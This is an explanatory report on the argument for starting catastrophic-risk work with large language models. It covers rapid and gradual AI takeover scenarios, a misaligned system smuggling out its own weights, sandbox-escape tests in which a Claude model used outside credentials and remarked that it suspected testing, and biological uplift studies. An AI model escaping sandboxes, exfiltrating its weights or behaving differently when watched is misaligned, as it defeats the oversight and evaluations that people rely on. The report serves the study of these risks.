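# Large language models as the place to start reducing catastrophic AI risk: the argument, the evidence and the objections

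## What does it mean to start with large language models?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers first train to predict large amounts of data, mostly text, and then train further with examples, feedback or rewards. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Some researchers and policy analysts hold that work to prevent an AI catastrophe should start with LLMs, because they are the most generally capable AI systems in existence and because people can study and govern them now. This report calls that position the LLM-first view. Its supporters use "start", and even "language model", in different senses, which causes much of the disagreement about the view.

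### How developers make a language model

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) starts from the fact that a language model assigns probabilities to text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this many times produces an essay or a computer program.

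The probabilities come from training. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, often with images and audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about the world but which developers have not yet trained to be useful.

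Post-training does that. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward is sometimes based on human preferences and sometimes on a check that a computer can make, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. Developers have used this kind of training to build "reasoning systems", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025, a growing share of the gains in ability came from post-training and from giving models more computation when people use them.

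The strongest systems are still built this way. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one Anthropic model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls that model the company's "most capable large language model" and describes pretraining on internet text, other datasets and material that other models generated, followed by post-training towards a written statement of values. Anthropic released version 5.2 two months later, and the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the account of training.

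Claude 5.1 outputs only text, but it can act when developers connect it to software that treats some of that text as commands to open a web page, run a program or save a note. Engineers call this software scaffolding. An LLM agent is a model with tools, a memory and a goal. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program can read the files, write a change, run the tests, read the error message and try again, without anyone watching each step. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if a person follows it, whereas an agent's bad step can do harm before anyone has seen it.

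### Two routes to catastrophe

In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reserve the word "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. They trace the danger to four sources: malicious use, competitive races between companies or countries, accidents in the organisations that build AI, and "rogue" AIs that escape control. Races and careless organisations often matter because they make it more likely that people will use AI to do terrible harm on purpose or that AI systems will end up in charge.

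Someone could deliberately misuse AI to cause a catastrophe. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo, hoping to bring about the end of the world, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cult had a motive to do much worse but lacked the means. The worry is that a capable AI system could give such a group the means.

The other route is takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and people can no longer stop them. The usually suspected cause is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse, where the user has the bad intent, from misalignment, where the AI system does. A misaligned system takes actions that it "knows" its developer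 did not want, though the paper uses "know" very loosely, so that an ingrained bias from training counts. The paper makes this distinction because the remedies differ. A developer can restrict a malicious user's access and guard the model from theft, but dealing with a misaligned system requires improving the training or else treating the system as an untrusted insider. The two routes can also combine. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of its own weights.

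Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, sorts the takeover stories in earlier writing into two classes.

In a rapid takeover, a single AI system quickly gains massive abilities, perhaps by rewriting its own code or seizing extra computing power. It defeats attempts to shut it down, suppresses rival AI systems and uses the whole world as raw material for its objective. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made this scenario famous. In Baum's version, an advanced LLM converts the planet into a factory for choosing better tokens, killing everyone as a side effect.

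In a gradual takeover, people entrust more and more of the economy to many AI systems that do useful work. Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, two AI safety researchers, developed this story in 2019 and 2021. Baum's LLM version begins with firms automating jobs and extends to the computers that run industry, the military and critical infrastructure. Profits rise, but eventually nobody can remove the automation without serious breakdowns. Human oversight lapses, the systems behave more and more erratically, and people lose access to the resources they need to live.

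The two stories call for different precautions. Examining individual models makes sense if the concern is a rapid takeover, which requires one extraordinarily capable system. A gradual takeover would instead result from a long run of ordinary commercial decisions, and no system would have to outwit anybody until late in the process, if at all. Technical research covers gradual takeover less well. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine control, and sets apart "passive" ones, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Shah and colleagues likewise leave out harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, since no change to a single system would have prevented them. Someone who mainly fears a gradual takeover could therefore accept every finding of LLM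 safety research and still think it had missed most of the problem.

### From hypothetical machines to actual ones

Fear of AI takeover is much older than language models. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it in the early decades of computing. For most of the time since, people were discussing machines that nobody had built. In 2012, for example, Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues analysed the dangers of a hypothetical "oracle" AI that would only answer questions, which is roughly the format ChatGPT later took.

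OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger model, a few months later. AI takeover then came up at a White House press conference, an open letter called for a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and a British government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit discussed LLMs as a possible precursor of systems that could take over. Baum calls LLMs "arguably" the first actual AI systems to raise significant concern about takeover. The qualifier is fair, since many critics thought the concern misplaced and Baum himself judged the models of the day to be far from capable of a takeover. By September 2026, developers were publishing assessments of the risks from their own models. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing added uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

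Researchers can run experiments on language models, which they could not do with hypothetical systems. This is probably the largest change that language models brought to the study of AI risk, and it accounts for much of the appeal of the LLM-first view. But an experiment on this year's model is direct evidence only about that model, so any conclusion about a later and stronger one needs a further argument.

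### Research, testing and rules

For a safety researcher, starting with LLMs means studying how and why existing models behave as they do, in the hope of finding methods that will also work on stronger ones. Shah and colleagues take this approach. They find it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they favour techniques that developers could quickly add to their current training methods. Their plan depends on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general abilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. If that assumption is wrong, the methods may fail on the stronger models, where they matter most.

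For a company or a government institute, starting with large language models means testing them for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Anthropic, for example, assesses whether each new model could replace the rare experts needed to make novel biological weapons. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, METR (an organisation that evaluates AI models) and Frontier Design also examined the newest Claude model before its release in November. Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Such results are informative even without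 a theory of future AI. However, the new model said it suspected it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, so its behaviour in tests is a poorer guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

For lawmakers, starting with large language models means writing rules for the models or for the companies that make them. Two examples are California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic names as binding on it or relevant to its compliance. Rules burden people who may not share the worry behind them, so they need a stronger justification than a research project does.

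A person can consistently accept one of these and reject another. In 2024, Baum wanted somebody to watch LLMs for warning signs but saw little case for drastic restrictions. Someone who thinks any AI takeover would come from a wholly different kind of machine can still want laboratories to check whether today's models would help a terrorist.

In all three fields, the view is about what should come first. It still allows spending on pandemic defences or on the theory of machines that do not exist yet. Shah and colleagues set priorities this way. They address the risks for which they can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, and defer more speculative ones, including novel dangers from superintelligence. A critic of the LLM-first view therefore has to show that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere or later, not just that other dangers exist. Defenders also have to argue for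 priority, since the fact that LLMs pose some danger does not show that they should come first.

### Narrow and broad definitions

If an LLM is defined as a program that only predicts text, the LLM-first view is easy to refute, and anyone who worries about advanced AI should worry about something else. Such a program has no task to complete and no tools to complete one with, and few people expect it to run the economy or conquer the world.

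It was once accurate to define a large language model as a next-token predictor. According to *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, developers trained GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 solely to match the patterns in their training text. Reinforcement learning then adjusted models according to how well they succeeded at a task, so their outputs were no longer pure predictions. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) argues that next-token prediction describes one stage of training, and that presenting it as the whole story confuses the public about AI. *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a LessWrong post, adds that even a model that emits one token at a time may prepare for later ones. Anthropic's researchers found that a model composing rhymed verse internally represented a rhyme before it reached the end of the line,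 and that they could change what it wrote by altering that representation.

Baum's scenario of a planet-sized token factory still relies on the narrow definition, since it assumes that an LLM's goal is to find the best next token. That is a reasonable reading of pre-training but a poor description of a model that developers have since rewarded for correct proofs and working software. If such a model has dangerous goals, they are as likely to come from the later training as from pre-training. Baum also considers whether LLMs might never form the idea of seizing resources because they merely recognise statistical patterns. He answers that a system with so little grasp of the outside world could probably not take it over anyway, so this possibility adds little reassurance.

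Broadly defined, an LLM is any system that developers pretrain on a large body of data and then shape by reinforcement learning. This definition covers nearly all leading general-purpose systems, including agents. It makes the view that we should start with LLMs much harder to refute but also less informative, because "start with language models" then means almost the same as "start with today's AI". Anyone who relies on this definition should not claim to have made a bold prediction about which technology will prove dangerous.

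From here on, this report uses "large language model" in a broad sense, but only for models whose pre-training data are mostly text. This excludes AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. It also excludes a drug-design system that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. In 2022 researchers altered that system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The term would also exclude a future AI that learned mainly by trial and error, without first learning to predict a large amount of human writing. Several critics expect the real danger to come from such a system.

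This definition is based on how people make the system and deliberately leaves open whether the system understands anything. Millière (2026) surveys a long dispute over whether the success of LLMs reflects human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching, and traces it to deep disagreements about language and mind. Nobody has to settle those disagreements to ask whether a model can help with a weapon or escape a sandbox.

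Some systems are hard to classify. For example, Meta's researchers built a program for the strategy game Diplomacy by joining a language model to separate planning algorithms. Baum thinks LLMs may contribute to takeover risk mainly as parts of larger systems like this. Such a system counts here as an LLM agent if the language model does most of the planning, but if another component does, critics can fairly cite it as an example for their side.

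## Why do some analysts put language models first?

The case for starting with language models usually turns up in fragments, such as a sentence in a research paper on why it studies LLMs, or a footnote on which models a proposed law should cover. Together the fragments make an argument with five premises:

1. LLMs are the most generally capable class of AI.
2. Dangerous AI systems will probably descend from LLMs.
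3. LLMs already exist, so people can test claims about them.
4. The strongest LLMs come from a few developers and from large training runs that are hard to hide, so rules can reach them.
5. LLMs will help people to build and check whatever comes next.

Hardly anyone needs all five, because different conclusions rest on different premises.

### How the argument developed

Researchers were the first to make the case, in 2021. People may one day have to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than any person has, and nobody could practise on such a system because none existed. But language models such as GPT-3 already outdid some people at some things. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed that researchers get people to oversee a model that was more capable than they were in some particular way, and look for methods that might also work in other subjects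 and on stronger models. For instance, people with no medical training could try to get reliable answers from a model trained on more medical knowledge than they had. Making the model bigger would not count, since that adds ability without improving alignment. The Alignment Newsletter headlined its summary as a case for practising alignment work on GPT-3.

Cotra thought some superhuman programs were more worth studying than others. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any person, but its makers never needed people to judge its moves, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Most of what people want from a general assistant has no such clear measure of success.

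Later that year, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) argued that anyone who can work on a problem directly should do so unless they have a good reason not to. Alignment researchers used to have one, because no general and highly capable AI was available to study. Most of them had therefore worked on theory, on very specialised systems, or on single techniques for part of the problem. That reason no longer applied once they could study language models.

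A team at Anthropic tried to make models of various sizes "helpful, honest, and harmless". Their simplest method was to put 14 invented conversations before each request as examples of good behaviour. This made the models more likely to pick out the better response, and larger models benefited more. Small models lost some of their ability at tasks such as programming, while large ones lost little or nothing. People have long worried that making models safer makes them less capable, and this experiment measured that effect, though only for one crude method.

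Askell and colleagues shared the concern that much stronger AI will pose a different kind of problem, but argued that work on current models would be useful whether it succeeded or failed. Success would provide a baseline for studying stronger models, and repeated failure would expose the hardest parts of the problem and strengthen the case for caution. This argument leaves out the most worrying result, in which a method works on every model researchers can test and then fails on a stronger one. The team planned to study how their methods scale and to try to break the ones that worked, which would reduce that danger but could not remove it.

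After ChatGPT's release, people began to use the argument to support rules as well as research. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, told a wider audience that investment predictably brings more capable models. GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computation to train as the first GPT, with hardly any change in design. OpenAI forecast a key measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 did. Yet nobody could forecast which skills a new model would have, steer its behaviour reliably, or explain its inner workings. Bowman supplied premises for the argument but did not draw the policy conclusion, and he thought people outside the field should lead on policy.

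*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, compulsory reporting and possibly licences for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so staff at some of the companies that the rules would bind helped to design those rules.

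### The most general AI there is

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) state the first premise most plainly. They explain that researchers do much of their experimental alignment work on LLMs because LLMs are "the most generally capable class of models" and so seem the most useful for learning about alignment and the most worrying if misaligned.

Breadth matters because it makes danger hard to foresee. Someone who builds a program to recommend videos has a fair idea of what it can do. A general model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for, and its developer does not know what customers will use it for. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules for the model itself as well as for particular uses, such as policing. They left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted laws could deal with cases where the developer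 intends or at least foresees the harm, such as training a model to make chemicals more toxic.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets research priorities after a conference with participants from 11 countries. It focuses on general-purpose AI, defined as systems that can do a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do them. This includes language models, models that also handle images or robot actions, and agents. It singles out agents because developers are working hard on them and their spread brings major new risks. Since the focus is based on how general a system is, the same reasoning would favour studying something other than an LLM if that became the most general kind of AI.

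No other kind of AI currently comes close to large language models (LLMs) in breadth of ability, though that ability is uneven. LLMs have helped to prove new mathematical results, but The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* notes that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of how far language models can go beyond language. Nine models took turns controlling a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to control the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

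The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot across a room without disturbing the packages in it. But the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Grasping was the persistent difficulty. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had the robot press the box between its palms with the fingers open.

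How general a model looks also depends on the software around it. Anthropic found in robot tests that models mostly fail when they drive the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. Better control software raised its success from five attempts in ten to ten in ten, with no change to the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffolding and 62.7% with standard scaffolding, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

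The choice of tasks also matters. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models designed for robots. Its follow-up, *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, found that the lead came from tasks that require some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra did badly at precise work, such as inserting tubes into a rack, and a couple more tasks of that kind might have put another model on top.

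None of this weakens the premise much, because it only compares LLMs with other kinds of AI. The best robot models beat Astra at precision but could not handle tasks that depended on meaning, and nobody expects them to prove theorems. The argument's weak point is the step from "most general" to "most dangerous". Yoshua Bengio notes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that a virus with little or no intelligence could destroy humanity. A model's generality is a good reason to check it for many kinds of danger, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

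The premise is also more likely to be true if "LLM" is defined broadly, and everyday usage is getting broader. *Robot-Use Agents*, a 2026 post on an MIT website, uses the term for agents such as Claude, while acknowledging that they now work with much more than language.

### Ancestors of the dangerous systems

The second premise is a prediction about how superhuman AI will be built. Writing in the early days of GPT-4, Bengio offered the working hypothesis that it could come from training a current generative model further, so that it reasons better, contradicts itself less, and can imagine plans and their alternatives. The reasoning systems developers have built since fit this hypothesis well.

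There are also commercial reasons to expect this. Bowman predicted that companies would want to use LLMs as agents wherever work needs flexible planning and has measurable results, as in software engineering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect agents to be built around an LLM, and think it plausible that something like an LLM will direct future robots. According to the research group Epoch AI, the robot maker Figure already uses OpenAI's models for a robot's reasoning, such as working out what needs doing and where objects belong. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their safety plan on the expectation that current methods will continue.

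Many experts have doubted how capable LLMs can become. In a 2022 survey that Bowman cites, 51% of language-technology researchers agreed that some important problems in their field would require structure designed by hand by experts, which would limit what LLMs can do. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the question concerned useful applications, not dangerous ones. Forecasters of the time also tended to underestimate LLMs. In one forecasting contest that began in 2021, LLMs took one year to pass the level that the consensus had expected for 2024. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the systems of 2026, but it shows that people who knew the technology well did not think its future was obvious.

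A more serious difficulty is that a system developed from LLMs may not resemble them. Bengio worries most about somebody finding a better algorithm, applying it with the data and computing power already in use, and getting a sudden jump in intelligence. The resulting system might well be developed from an LLM, but the jump would break the assumption of approximate continuity that Shah and colleagues rely on.

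### Something to experiment on

In his FAQ, Bengio has an imaginary sceptic ask whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replies that AI was well past that stage, since ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users. Researchers also had good clues from its models about what AI could do and what it still lacked. He had once thought much as the sceptic did, but changed his mind when ChatGPT and GPT-4 made superhuman AI look closer.

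But tests on real systems are easy to misread. Bowman warns that a model may fail at a task and then succeed when somebody rewords the request. Months after GPT-3's release, for example, users found that it did much better on reasoning problems if they asked it to think step by step. Testers may therefore miss a dangerous ability because they asked in the wrong way. They may also overestimate a model that succeeds once, since it may have memorised the answer.

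Tests of behaviour have another problem. More capable models are better at recognising the circumstances of their training, so they are more likely to learn to behave well in those circumstances and differently elsewhere. Mythos 5.2's remarks about being in a test are a recent sign of this problem.

The ease of testing LLMs is a reason to begin with them only if there is a separate reason to connect them with catastrophe. Researchers can experiment on chess programs too, but that does not make chess programs worth studying as a way to reduce catastrophic risk.

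### A small number of large targets

The fourth premise mainly interests people who want rules. Anderljung and colleagues point out that the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run. Many more people can therefore misuse such a model than can make one, so it is easier for a regulator to deal with the handful of companies that train the models than to watch everyone who might misuse them. The amount of computation used in training gives a rough first indication of which models to look at, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, probably more than anyone had used at the time.

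They acknowledged how much this depends on training staying expensive. They wrote that if millions of people could build a frontier model, it might be better to regulate how people use the models and to protect society against dangerous uses. They had also collected cases of models spreading quickly. In one case, Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

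More recent models make the problem look worse. Willison (2025) quotes a report that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train, though the figure came from an unnamed source and CNBC could not verify it. A developer ran the trillion-parameter model on two high-end desktop computers. Rules that apply only to large training runs cannot control what people do with a model they have already downloaded.

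But matching last year's ability cheaply is different from being the first to reach a new one. If dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models, then rules for a few companies can give everyone else some warning and time to prepare. The rules cannot keep those abilities from spreading forever, so anyone who argues that regulation will do more than delay them needs other support for that claim.

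People who want a cap on the size of training runs sometimes rely on a weaker premise. They argue that nobody knows where the danger begins, but that very large runs are a sensible place to start, and that the limit should err on the low side if the result could be human extinction. They accept that the cap would have to fall as algorithms improve. This argument doesn't require an exact account of how risk rises with computation, but it still depends on risk rising with computation and on the danger being serious enough to justify stopping a good deal of harmless work.

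### Help with what comes next

LLMs already help to make other LLMs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe constitutional AI, a method in which a language model provides feedback that developers would otherwise collect from people. LLMs may also help to build other kinds of AI. *Understanding Robots* predicts that engineers will use Astra to generate training data and simulated environments for robots, even if Astra proves too slow to control them.

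Some people's hopes for safety depend on help from AI itself. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats help with aligning the next generation of AI as one of the benefits people would need from a very capable system to move safely to a still more capable one. Bengio agrees that AI could help defend against criminals and rogue systems, but notes that the defending AI would probably have to be safe and aligned too. The trustworthiness of LLMs therefore matters even to someone who thinks the eventual danger will come from a completely different kind of machine.

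Some critics object that the help may arrive too late. They believe that an AI able to make real progress on alignment would have to be so capable that it was already dangerous, so people would need a solution before they could safely ask for one. That seems too strong for routine work, such as running experiments or looking for errors in code, where people can check the results. The objection is more convincing for original ideas that no human can easily judge. The value of this premise depends heavily on how much alignment research is of each kind, which is still unclear.

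### Which conclusion needs which premise

The case for rules against misuse depends on the fewest assumptions about the future. If a model on sale today could help somebody make a weapon, there is a reason to regulate it whatever kind of AI comes later. The case does assume that LLMs are general enough to assist with many sorts of harm, and that there are few enough developers for a regulator to reach. Very cheap training would badly weaken it, because many more developers could then train models.

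For alignment research, almost the reverse is true. A researcher can study a model however many companies make such models. But besides models to experiment on, the research needs some connection between them and the systems that might one day take over. Those systems might descend from LLMs, so that lessons from LLMs apply to them, or reliable LLMs might help people make other systems reliable. Someone who rejects both possibilities can still want LLMs to behave well for the sake of current users, but has little reason to expect the work to prevent a takeover unless its methods also happen to suit unrelated kinds of AI.

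Limits on training can prevent a takeover only if the dangerous system comes from a large training run roughly like today's and governments can find and stop that run. Doubts about either condition weaken the case for such limits.

The two main aims can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, because a system that does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. A laboratory that gets better at alignment therefore has more reason to care who can retrain its models.

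## Can language models help people cause mass harm?

If language models can help people kill on a large scale, that is a reason to start with them even if no AI system ever takes over. Biological attacks get most of the attention because a disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it, but terrorists have rarely carried them out. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, count 36 biological attacks among the 209,706 terrorist attacks in one database covering 50 years, and the typical one killed nobody. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve-agent attack, also tried botulinum toxin and failed because it did not understand the bacterium that produces the toxin.

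Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the usual explanation, that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources to do it with a pathogen. Researchers have spent several years studying whether LLMs can supply the expertise.

### How to measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM. They set everyone the same task and score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in scores probably comes from the model. The internet-only group matters because a model that only repeats a textbook gives an attacker nothing new.

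The studies differ most in what they score, which may be a written plan, answers to test questions or living cells in a dish. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* notes that developing parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Every study therefore scores a substitute for an attack, and much of the disagreement about AI and biology is about how good the substitutes are.

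Mouton and colleagues, at the think tank RAND, ran one of the earliest such studies, with models from the summer of 2023. Teams of three researchers played groups such as a doomsday cult and had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two LLMs. Experts in biology and security scored each plan for feasibility on a nine-point scale, and found none good enough to carry out. The plans averaged 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

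The make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. An extra team skilled at getting round a model's refusals wrote the highest-scoring plan, but its success in biology came mostly from reading scientific papers. Refusals slowed several teams, so the study partly measured the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. It had so few teams that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) argued that policymakers should treat this study and another early one as guides to better research, not as conclusive findings. The models are now more than three years old, so the study provides little evidence about what current ones can do.

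### A test that models pass and virologists fail

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) consists of 322 questions, written by the non-profit SecureBio, about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. They are meant to test practical knowledge that people usually learn by working in a lab and cannot easily find online. Expert virologists averaged only about 22%, even on questions from their own specialities, but the scoring is strict. A question may offer up to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others.

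In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields, according to METR (2026). By the spring of 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, which Hindustan Times compares to the performance of teams of top virologists.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider this test much more informative than the alternatives. One alternative uses questions closer to those in a science quiz. Another plants errors in published procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. They think a poor score on such tests is much easier to interpret than a good one. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to help anyone much, but one that can may still be of little use to somebody who lacks equipment, materials or manual skill, or who does not know what to ask. *Beam Model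 Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes the test as a measure of risky virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

### Novices at a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments attempted eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. Access to LLMs raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, with accuracy rising about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds.

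On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with LLMs, which was above the experts' average. Novices with LLMs also beat experts on two of the three other tests that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten novices took the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people did the longer programming tasks, with random assignment.

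The novices often did worse than the same models working alone. They evidently didn't always know when to trust an answer, and other people may learn to use the models better. On one long virology problem, though, the models gave no advantage, and people with LLMs scored 53% against 58% for those without. The researchers had given every participant the key paper for that problem, so perhaps much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information.

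Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with LLMs showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a developer may reasonably want a model to answer for a student or a vaccine researcher. The result does show how hard it is to block dangerous biology without also blocking much ordinary biology.

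### Novices in a laboratory

Until 2026, the few trials in real laboratories had ten participants or fewer. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether LLMs helped ten novices make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. It found no significant benefit, but a trial with ten people could have detected only an enormous effect.

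Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for a trial organised by the non-profit Active Site. The participants had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to complete tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. They received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory skills or told them which materials to use. Half of them could use the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

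Four of the 77 people with access to LLMs completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models made no detectable difference on this measure, which the researchers had chosen before the trial began. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the people who used the models most did no better than those who used them least.

Other results were more favourable to the models. Among participants with LLMs, 69% learned to keep cells alive in culture, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. More of the LLM group reached each of the steps that the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. A statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with LLMs. The plausible range ran from about a quarter lower to 2.6 times as high, so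 the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or even some hindrance.

The trial was large for its kind, but so few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

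People also disagreed about why the models helped so little. Many took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on skills nobody can learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reached a different view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after going back to the participants' notebooks and chat records. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. Many in the LLM group requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. The original analysis still counted 56 of the 60 who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, which looks like a failure of hands-on skill. But only 29 had tried something that could have worked, so as many as 41% of those with a workable approach succeeded.

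Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This weakens the reassurance that many took from the original result, although a new trial might not find more uplift, since some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for 2026.

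### Experts, and why developers added safeguards

People with some scientific training may be a greater worry than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from LLMs than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. LLMs could also help an expert in one field work in a neighbouring one.

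Anthropic tested its Mythos and Opus models with biologists with doctorates. Hindustan Times reports that the biologists worked much faster with the models and wrote better procedures for complex virology experiments than people who had only the internet. Yet every procedure contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. When the experts proposed an unworkable idea, the models often elaborated on it encouragingly. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, points out that people who need a model's help will struggle to notice when its advice is wrong. This difficulty protects the public more against novices than against trained scientists, and it will matter less if the models make fewer errors.

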